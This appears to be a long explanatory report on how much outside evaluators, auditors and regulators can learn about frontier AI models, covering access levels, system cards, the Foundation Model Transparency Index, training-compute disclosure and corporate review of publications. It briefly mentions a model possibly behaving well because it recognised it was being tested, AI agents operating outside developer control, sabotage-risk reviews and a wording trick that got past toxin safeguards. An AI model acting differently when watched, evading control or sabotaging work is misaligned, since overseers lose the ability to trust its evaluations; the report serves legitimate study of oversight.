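# Transparency of AI systems' internal details to outside assessors

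## What outside assessors need to know and the words for it

An AI company knows far more about its models than anyone who has to judge them. Its staff know what data went into a model, how much computing power the training took, which tests the model failed and what managers decided afterwards. Facts like these, which only the company holds, are the system's internal details. Outside assessors are the evaluators, auditors, regulators, government institutes and academics who judge a system or the company that made it without working for that company. Transparency concerns how many of these details reach assessors, in what form, and whether anyone can rely on them.

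The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard, test and deploy most advanced models. They know least about models that companies use only in-house. The report also accepts that companies sometimes have to withhold details to protect trade secrets. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many details that matter for the safety of the most capable systems are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret, so independent experts should examine them and publish conclusions that others can use.

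### How a model is made, and the records it leaves

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time whenever the model makes mistakes. Work on access also often refers to activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a particular input, and gradients, the signals used to determine which way to adjust each weight.

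To build a model, developers and data workers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of what they do not want. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers prepare the base model for use by training it further on chosen examples, then rewarding the outputs they like and penalising the ones they don't. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

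A model is one part of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Developers add further safeguards when they build the system, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. They then deploy it to the public, to business customers through an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software sends requests), or only to their own staff. After deployment, they monitor how people use the system and keep changing it.

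Brundage and colleagues list the records that an assessor might ask for, as do Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Sorted by stage, the main ones are these:

| Stage | Internal details it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources included and excluded; filtering rules; the share of "dual-use" material, which has both peaceful and harmful uses; estimates of what slipped past the filters |
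| Pre-training | Architecture; training settings; logs of computing power; checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way) |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning examples; safety training data; "helpful-only" versions without the training to refuse |
| Internal testing | Methods, thresholds and full results; transcripts of staff attacking their own model |
| System integration | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions); tools and permissions; error rates of the filters |
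| Deployment and monitoring | System logs; incident records; user complaints; known vulnerabilities |
| Decisions at every stage | Approval emails; escalation threads; internal reports; board minutes |

Small items on this list can change what a test result means. If a model fails to answer a question about making a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, or a line in the system prompt may forbid the answer. An assessor who has not read the system prompt may be unable to tell which. If the line is the reason, the model might answer once someone removes it.

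### Who assesses from outside

Governments have set up specialist institutes. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year and tests leading systems before and after launch. It examines what a model can do that threatens the public and whether the safeguards hold. It describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged". According to the UK government, the findings go to AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts.

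The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on national security. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Similar partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

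Nonprofit evaluators tend to focus on one kind of danger. METR studies what AI agents can do on their own and, more recently, what they might do inside the companies that make them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers "rogue deployments", in which AI agents would operate outside their developer's control, and draws on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research looks for deception. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored low on deception, Apollo cautioned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

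Much like an accountant, a commercial auditor asks whether the company does what it claims and meets the relevant standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which covers much more than testing a model. They judged that auditing of that kind did not yet exist for the most advanced AI in January 2026, though they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Customers and insurers are the obvious buyers of audits, since they have to price risks they cannot see.

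Academics ask the widest range of questions, such as whether a system discriminates or flatters its users, and mostly work with the publicly available product. Regulators ask whether a company has obeyed the law. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access.

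*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams have the deepest technical access, but outside researchers and ordinary users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. No group, including the company, therefore sees everything. An assessor's position also affects their independence. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) distinguish a small number of embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, from a large body of third-party auditors, who are more independent but see less.

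### Four kinds of access

The usual terms come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and introduced a fourth. One of the paper's examples, whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics, can illustrate all four.

An assessor with **black-box access** can only send inputs and see outputs. To test for pandering, she might ask the same question about taxes twice, presenting herself first as a conservative and then as a liberal. If the answers differ in the expected direction, she has found pandering, but she learns little from matching answers because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations.

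**Grey-box access** adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word, or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Both answers might begin with "Yes" even though the probability of "Yes" drops from 95% to 60% when the user changes sides, and an assessor who sees only the text would miss that drop.

**White-box access** lets the assessor inspect or alter the weights, activations and gradients. She can now train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the guess is impossible, Casper and colleagues argue, that is stronger evidence against pandering than a pile of innocuous answers. (It is weaker than it sounds if the classifier was simply a poor one, and they acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.)

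**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how people made the model and how they use it: data, code, documents, logs, internal findings, and interviews with staff. With this access, the assessor can find out who rated the model's answers during post-training. If nearly all the raters shared one political outlook, she has a likely cause for what she saw in the other tests. This kind of access comes in degrees. For training data, Charnock and colleagues class a list of excluded topics and sources as minimal disclosure, and a full breakdown of the dataset, with controlled searches of it, as comprehensive.

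Grey-box access includes everything black-box access allows, and white-box access includes everything both allow. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three, so an assessor may have many documents but no model to test, or the reverse.

Researchers define these labels differently. Brundage and colleagues count chain of thought as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning a model on the assessor's own data as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an accident, uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without the weights. This is roughly what a business holds when it runs another firm's model. A statement that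 an evaluator "had grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator could see or do. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by ordering access in levels, from the output, through the model's raw scores, to its internal layers one by one, and measuring the value of each level in experiments.

### What downloadable weights leave out

Some companies, including the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' weights. This gives the public white-box access, but the weights don't reveal everything about a model.

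Training produces a model's weights, but the weights don't include a record of it. Each training example slightly changes a vast number of values, and later examples change the same values again. The file doesn't list the documents used, what the filters removed or which contractor wrote the safety examples. Researchers can sometimes get a model to recite passages from its training data. This is good evidence that those passages were in the data, but it doesn't show what else the collection contained. Casper and colleagues write that white-box access allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning and study of the model's internals, but that assessors need outside-the-box access to evaluate the data or the developer's methods. They cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets by searching the datasets directly.

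Assessors who download a model's weights do not get the company's internal test results, which were never part of the model. The company keeps these in its own files, and some may concern an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version that it did not release. The download also leaves out the filters and monitoring that run alongside the model in the company's own product. Some developers publish a great deal about how they built their models, but releasing the weights does not commit them to doing so.

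### The documents

Companies write a few types of document for outsiders. A *system card*, or model card, accompanies a new model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a financial statement, because the company prepares it about itself and someone else should check it. A *technical report* is closer to a scientific paper and covers architecture, training methods and performance, in as much detail as the developer chooses. Companies do not strictly separate the two.

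A *safety framework* is a company's plan for managing risks as its models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. An assessor can compare what a company later does with what its framework says it will do.

In a *risk report*, a developer states how dangerous its current models are and gives evidence for that judgement. METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argues that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development is very low. The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's August 2026 report covers capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and the overall level of danger for each type of risk. He adds that a trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so. A developer may produce two versions of a risk report,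 a full one for reviewers and a public one with passages removed.

An *internal overview* is a summary that a company writes for its own staff, executives or board of how it built, tested and judged a system. Outsiders seldom see one. It may well be the most useful of these documents to an assessor, because its writers expected colleagues to make decisions with it and had less reason to polish it. A company might hesitate to share it for the same reasons.

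### Publishing, showing and checking

People who argue about transparency often conflate publication, confidential access and verification. For example, a company publishes the amount of computing power used to train a model when it prints the figure in its system card. It gives confidential access when it shows an auditor the training logs under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor verifies the figure by checking whether it matches the logs and the hardware records. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true.

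Publication, confidential access and verification do not always occur together. A published number may be wrong. An auditor can confirm a number that is never made public, or read a confidential file without checking its claims. The word "transparency" is also used in more than one way. Brundage and colleagues reserve it for full public disclosure, but note that others, as in the EU's Code of Practice, also use it for information that a company gives privately to a regulator.

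In its work with Anthropic, METR has mostly had confidential access to information and has done some checking. For a pilot review, METR (2025) read both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of a risk report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted text when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence for the sabotage review included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had far more information than the public, but the answers were statements by the company. A reviewer can test such statements for consistency without being able to see what they are based on.

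Sometimes assessors get much less access. Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluation of an OpenAI model in which the company gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation is useful because a false one could badly embarrass the company, but readers still have to trust OpenAI's comparison of the two sets of results.

An auditor who has checked every document provided must still confirm that the company has disclosed all the relevant systems, training runs and decisions, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. An undisclosed training run will not show up as an error in the files on the others. To find it, the auditor would need an independent record, such as a full account of what the company's chips were doing at the time.

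## Measuring how much is already public

An assessor can start work without asking a company for anything. She picks one model and one date and collects what the company has published about that model, usually in the system card, the technical report, the company's website and policies, its code repositories, and its filings with regulators. She then lists the details she needs and notes whether the company discloses each one, where, and in enough detail to be useful. Afterward, she can ask the company to fill the gaps.

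Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the best-known measure of how much AI companies make public, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, on which people build other products.) The latest edition as of early December 2026, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators.

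Their experience also shows how easily a search can miss things. For six companies, the team searched the public record by hand and had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources separately. On 8 to 17 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the people had missed, and on 4 to 16 it missed material that they had found. It did best on facts scattered over many web pages and worst on facts buried in a long technical document. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything. An assessor who finds nothing on a subject should probably search again, by a different method, before writing "not disclosed".

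### How a company earns a point

Each indicator has a name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model's design, test results, risks and release. The other 36 concern what happens after release, including usage policies, monitoring and the number of users. A company gets one point or none for each indicator, and its score is the total.

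Until 2024, a company could earn the point for the capabilities indicator with any clear description of several things its model could do, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues decided that answers as broad as "text generation" were uninformative, so the 2025 version requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically trained for in post-training. Seven of the 13 companies did so. Most of the others listed things their models were good at without saying whether they had trained for them.

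The cost indicator covers how much the company spent to build the model. IBM earned the point by reporting a cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave a total of $7–8 million and a rougher breakdown. No other company gave a figure.

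A company that trains on rented machines may not know how much electricity they used. Since 2025 it can earn the point for energy use by stating that it lacks the figure and naming the firm that has it. This seems fair to the company and tells an assessor whom to ask, but a company can therefore earn the point even when the figure isn't public.

The team contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model. The team wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out. Two team members scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft scores and could dispute them or add information. On average, companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer,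 gained 19 points.

That exchange is useful because the published answers include some information that was not public before. It also means that a score partly reflects how much time a company's staff spent on the questionnaire. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25, although companies willing to fill in a long form about transparency are presumably already more open. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, and they have no score. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not regard itself as an AI developer.

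### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Individual scores in December 2025 ranged from 14 to 95.

| Company and model scored in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | Weights | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | 64 | 95 | Open | Company |
| Writer (Palmyra X5) | 56 | 72 | Closed | Company |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6) | 75 | 66 | Open | Company |
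| Anthropic (Claude 4) | 51 | 46 | Closed | Index team |
| Google (Gemini 2.5) | 47 | 41 | Closed | Company |
| Amazon (Nova Premier) | 41 | 39 | Closed | Company |
| OpenAI (o3) | 49 | 35 | Closed | Company |
| DeepSeek (R1) | – | 32 | Open | Index team |
| Meta (Llama 4) | 60 | 31 | Open | Company |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3) | – | 26 | Open | Index team |
| Mistral (Medium 3) | 55 | 18 | Closed | Index team |
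| Midjourney (V7) | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |
| xAI (Grok 3) | – | 14 | Closed | Index team |

Some of the rise and fall in the averages comes from changes in method, though Wan and colleagues also say that the earlier progress has deteriorated. The 2023 team searched for information that companies had already published. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as before. The 2024 rise reflected a real increase in public information, because companies responded to the team's request by releasing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

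Most of the 17-point fall comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies that appear in both editions averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. The four companies new to the index in 2025 averaged under 22 points.

Even the 6 points partly reflect changes in the indicators and in participation. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025. Fifty-five were new, and the team adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. A few became easier. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each type. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral and Anthropic wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so they gave up an easy way to disclose more. That may account for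 some of Mistral's 37-point fall.

Some direct evidence shows companies becoming more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Fewer companies than before described the stages of their training. Rankings are also useful evidence, since every company in an edition faces the same questions. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Meta's Llama 2 ranked first when the index began. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 and took the bottom two places in 2025. Stricter questions alone can't explain that fall, especially since IBM answered the same questions and got the highest score in the index's history.

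### Which subjects stay hidden

The total score matters less to an assessor than which areas the points come from. Companies disclosed the most about their rules for users and the least about what went into the model.

| Subject | Average share of points earned | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight of 13 companies disclose nothing, not even the size of the dataset |
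| Usage data | 25% | No company gives detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclose the amount used in the final training run |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | Only IBM names the sources it licensed |
| Risks | 32% | Four companies tested for risks before release and published results at release |
| Safeguards in the model | 37% | Three companies publish evidence of how well their safeguards work |
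| Release | 69% | Every company publishes terms of use and a change log |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Every company says which uses it permits and prohibits |

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that competition discourages them from describing their computing power. Most developers face these pressures, but IBM earned all 34 points for resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so disclosure seems to depend a good deal on what each company chooses.

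Twelve of the 13 companies report how capable their models are, but only AI21 Labs and IBM publish the code and prompts that someone else would need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data, so a reader of a system card can't tell whether a model scored well because it had memorised the answers. Eight companies list the safeguards they added in post-training, five say which risk each safeguard addresses, and three report how well the safeguards work. None publishes enough for an outsider to repeat the tests of how well they work.

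A system card can also omit basic facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points on a group of four indicators that includes the model's size and architecture.

The developers of the best-known models tend to be open about the same things. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body for advanced AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. They do slightly better than the other companies on policies and monitoring, and considerably worse on the resources behind their models. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% on safeguards, but none on computing power. Wan and colleagues found no sign that the Forum coordinates these disclosures. They think its members want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. An assessor of a leading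 model will therefore probably find plenty of policy documents and very little about how the company made the model.

### Open weights and business customers

In 2025, the five companies that let people download their flagship model's weights averaged 50 points, and the other eight averaged 35. IBM accounted for about three-quarters of that gap, and without it the open developers averaged 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are among the most widely used, averaged 30, which is below the closed companies' average. Writer, which does not release its flagship model's weights, came second overall.

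Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that little has changed since. None of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together, so publishing all three is possible, at least for a developer with public funding.

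The type of customer makes a bigger difference. Wan and colleagues class a company as business-focused if it sells access to its model through an API but has no mobile app, consumer-focused if it has only the app, and hybrid if it has both. The four business-focused companies averaged 68 points, the seven hybrids 30 and the two consumer-focused companies 23. The gap is still large without IBM, but there are too few companies to rely on the exact numbers. A plausible reason for the gap is that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks, so they ask where the data came from and what the tests showed, while people using a chatbot at home rarely ask and could do little with the answers.

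### What a point is worth to an assessor

The index team checks whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true. When eight companies describe how they protect their weights from theft, each earns a point without having to let anyone inspect the protections.

A true statement can also mislead. Meta reported that training its model caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions by one accounting method and none by another, because the company matches its electricity use with renewable energy purchases. Both figures may be correct, but a reader who saw only the zero would badly underestimate how much the training added to demand on local power stations.

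All indicators also count equally. Disclosing the name of a company's web crawler adds as much to its score as disclosing the computing power used in the final training run, so two companies with the same score may have disclosed information useful to quite different people. An assessor studying biological weapons would care a great deal about risk tests and filtered data, and hardly at all about water use. Instead of relying on the total, she would do better to pick out the 15 or 20 indicators that bear on her question and read the underlying answers, which the index team publishes for every company.

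### Safety frameworks, agents and late system cards

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Most did not state in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or how capable a model would have to be before the company paused its development. Seven companies earned the Transparency Index's point for disclosing risk thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues' ratings suggest that a public threshold can still be too vague for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed it.

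Developers publish even less about agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), covers 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no public information about third-party tests. Many of these agents run on another company's model that does have a system card, but the card is of limited help because an agent's tools and permissions create dangers that the model alone doesn't have.

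The timing of publication matters as well. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and took about six weeks to publish a card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. That is reasonable if the model adds no new danger, but the evidence would normally be in the card, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it. A late card has a similar drawback, because many people may already be using the model by the time an assessor can question the tests.

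Many of the leading models of 2026 have model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns these documents into trading cards so that people can compare them, and invites readers to look for gaps in the reporting. It includes Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An assessor should record each card's publication date next to the model's release date, since the two may differ, and save a copy in case the company revises the card.

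Some companies have also begun to publish information that the 2025 index found missing. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The last of these is one of the index's indicators, and Anthropic had earned no points for computing power in 2025. In November, OpenAI published its models' pre-training loss over time, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing it despite the real downside for the company. In December, Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve and a statement about training compute.

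### What silence about training compute costs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies know this number and could publish it in a single line, but hardly any do. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, looked at a timeline of leading models and found no figures reported by the developers themselves. Almost every leading model of the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate.

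Where estimates exist, they mostly come from the research group Epoch AI, and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that they can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. It is easy to see why. One common method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose a company used 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at 40% of full speed for two months, or about 5 million seconds:

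50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5,000,000 = 10^26 operations

An outsider may have to guess all four numbers, and the errors multiply. If the company used half as many chips as guessed, for half as long, the estimate is four times too high.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026).

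The next day, on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) drew attention to the disclosure, and a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov explained how it changed his estimates for the Claude Opus 4 series. He had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, or about 50,000 chips' worth of computing power, but now thought 25,000 chips more likely. He also cut his estimate of the number of weights the model uses at each step from 650 billion to 450 billion, and changed his assumptions about the number format used in training and how efficiently the chips run. Because he had based these estimates on one another, a single missing figure had made several of them wrong.

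The error matters because it affects what people think is driving progress. Bachler distinguishes computing power from know-how, meaning better ways to design and train models. Growth in computing power depends on chip factories, power stations and planning permission, all of which take years. Know-how has no such bottlenecks. If outsiders overestimate how much computing power went into a model, they will underestimate the role of know-how, and they may overestimate how much physical limits will slow AI down.

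Forecasts and policies rely on the same numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, partly to inform regulation that uses such thresholds. If capable models need less computing power than people thought, a regulator using a 10^26 threshold will miss some of them. backslashN worried that proposed international agreements would fail for the same reason, since many depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir_Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities require, which Anthropic's statement does not settle.

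Anthropic's disclosure is much less informative than a table of figures would be. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov suspects that these include the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable. "Under 10^26" gives only an upper limit. Nobody outside the company has checked the claim. It also covers only Anthropic, which believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so estimates for Google or OpenAI may not be too high by the same amount.

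Publishing a single number per model would also raise problems. A reader of Ritchie's article objected that companies count operations in different ways, so their figures might not be comparable. The objection is fair, since Anthropic had to clarify afterwards that its limit included post-training. The final run may also be a small part of the total. It accounted for only $2 million of the $10 million IBM spent on its Granite model. The Transparency Index therefore has separate indicators for the final run and for all the computing power used in development. A company that published both figures and explained how it counted would answer most of the objection.

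Ritchie thinks companies could release their numbers the same day. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported a more reluctant view from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. According to its article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt the company's competitive position somewhat, but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret.

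## How companies decide what to publish

Several groups inside an AI company must approve a disclosure like Anthropic's statement about training compute, and any of them may shorten, delay or stop it. The leading AI companies rarely describe this process, and outsiders learn about it mostly from leaks, former staff and press reports.

### From internal overview to public release

The best evidence comes from internal messages at Google and Meta that reporters or members of Congress obtained. The full sequence of steps is an inference from those fragments. Companies surely order the steps differently, and at a small company one person may handle several.

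Suppose an internal overview contains this passage: "Without safeguards, the model gave usable answers to 14 of 40 questions about toxins. With safeguards, it gave usable answers to 3, all because of the same trick of wording. We had nine days and wanted three weeks."

The staff who ran the tests usually write the first public draft. They check the numbers and decide what an outside reader needs, so they tend to leave out abandoned tests, early checkpoints and complaints about the schedule. The nine days in the example come from Fortune (2024), which cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test GPT-4o before launch.

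Research managers then ask whether the results are right and whether a competitor could use them. At Google DeepMind, researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, according to a Financial Times story quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Managers are most likely to cut new training methods and unflattering comparisons with other companies' models. In the example, a manager might remove an explanation of how the company trained its safeguards.

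A security reviewer looks for anything that would help a reader misuse the model, get around its safeguards or steal its weights. The reviewer would almost certainly cut an example of wording that gets around the safeguards, at least until engineers had fixed the flaw. This step is the least documented, but a person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company routinely publishes research on security flaws after giving those affected time to fix them.

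Communications staff consider how the text will look in a headline and whether it fits what the company says elsewhere. In the toxin example, "14 of 40" would make an alarming headline, even though it describes a version that the public can't use. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), a Reuters story reprinted by Business Recorder, describes a procedure at Google under which researchers consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they take up subjects such as face analysis.

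After the lawyers have read the text, a senior manager or committee decides whether and when to release it. By then the passage might read, "Our safeguards substantially reduced harmful answers to questions about toxins." The sentence is true, and each reviewer could defend the cuts they made. But a reader can no longer tell that some questions got past the safeguards, that these failures had a common cause, or that the testers wanted more time. An assessor who obtains the drafts and the reviewers' comments can see who removed each fact and ask why.

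### What lawyers look for

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that publishes its recipe for mixing training data permanently loses this protection, and competitors may use the recipe. The company normally keeps the protection if it shows the recipe to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. Lawyers may also delay a paper until the company has applied for a patent, because in Europe an inventor who publishes first generally loses the right to one.

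A description of training data can also become evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, without giving their sources. Authors who sued the company in 2023 cited that list and argued that a collection as large as Books2 could only have come from pirate libraries. In a separate case against Anthropic, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

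The clearest example of a company paper losing its legal analysis before publication comes from Google. In December 2020 the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described a paper showing that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A draft discussed how this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. The researchers removed that discussion after company reviews that took more than 100 emails, and Google then published the paper. Outside assessors could still read the technical finding, but not the company's own view of its legal implications.

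Lawyers also look for claims that could later appear misleading. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and customers can sue over broken promises. "The filter blocks questions about toxins" becomes false the first time the filter fails, so a careful lawyer will prefer "we designed the filter to block questions about toxins", which is more accurate but less informative. A failure rate such as "3 of 40" would be more useful to an assessor, but if somebody later got hurt, it would also show that the company had known about the weakness. A company that withholds the number risks being accused of concealing the weakness, so lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether to publish it.

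A company that plans to sell shares has to be especially careful about what it publishes, because US law restricts what it may say to attract investors before and during the sale. When Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, its public notice was a few sentences long and gave no price or number of shares. The notice cited Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering if it includes only a few basic facts. Lawyers probably also read research announcements more closely in the months around an offering, though there is no direct evidence of this.

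Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can sue over misleading statements. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that the main rule against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. Publishing only favourable test results may be a half-truth, but investors can't sue a company for publishing none unless another law requires disclosure. A lawyer worried about a partial figure can complete it or remove it, and removing it is quicker.

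### Meta and the research that lawyers reviewed

Lawyers can also influence what a company's own researchers study and write down. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers had done this with research on children's safety in virtual reality. The case doesn't involve language models, but it is the most detailed public account of lawyers shaping internal safety research at a company that also develops advanced AI.

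*Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025) summarises a Washington Post report on documents that four Meta employees gave to Congress. The employees say that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics six weeks after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked studies of Instagram's effects on teenage girls in 2021. The new policy suggested two ways to reduce the risk of such research. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege would keep their communications confidential, or they could describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

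Two former Meta researchers testified before a Senate subcommittee on September 9. According to The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025), they and others alleged that the company used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto safety research. A letter to Meta published by Senator Blackburn's office cites the employees' exhibits and says that researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image. A study designed that way would contain no alarming findings on either subject, even if nothing were deleted from it.

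Whistleblower Aid (2025), the legal nonprofit representing the employees, also accuses Meta of repeatedly deleting or doctoring research that showed children, some 10 or younger, encountering grooming and sexual harassment.

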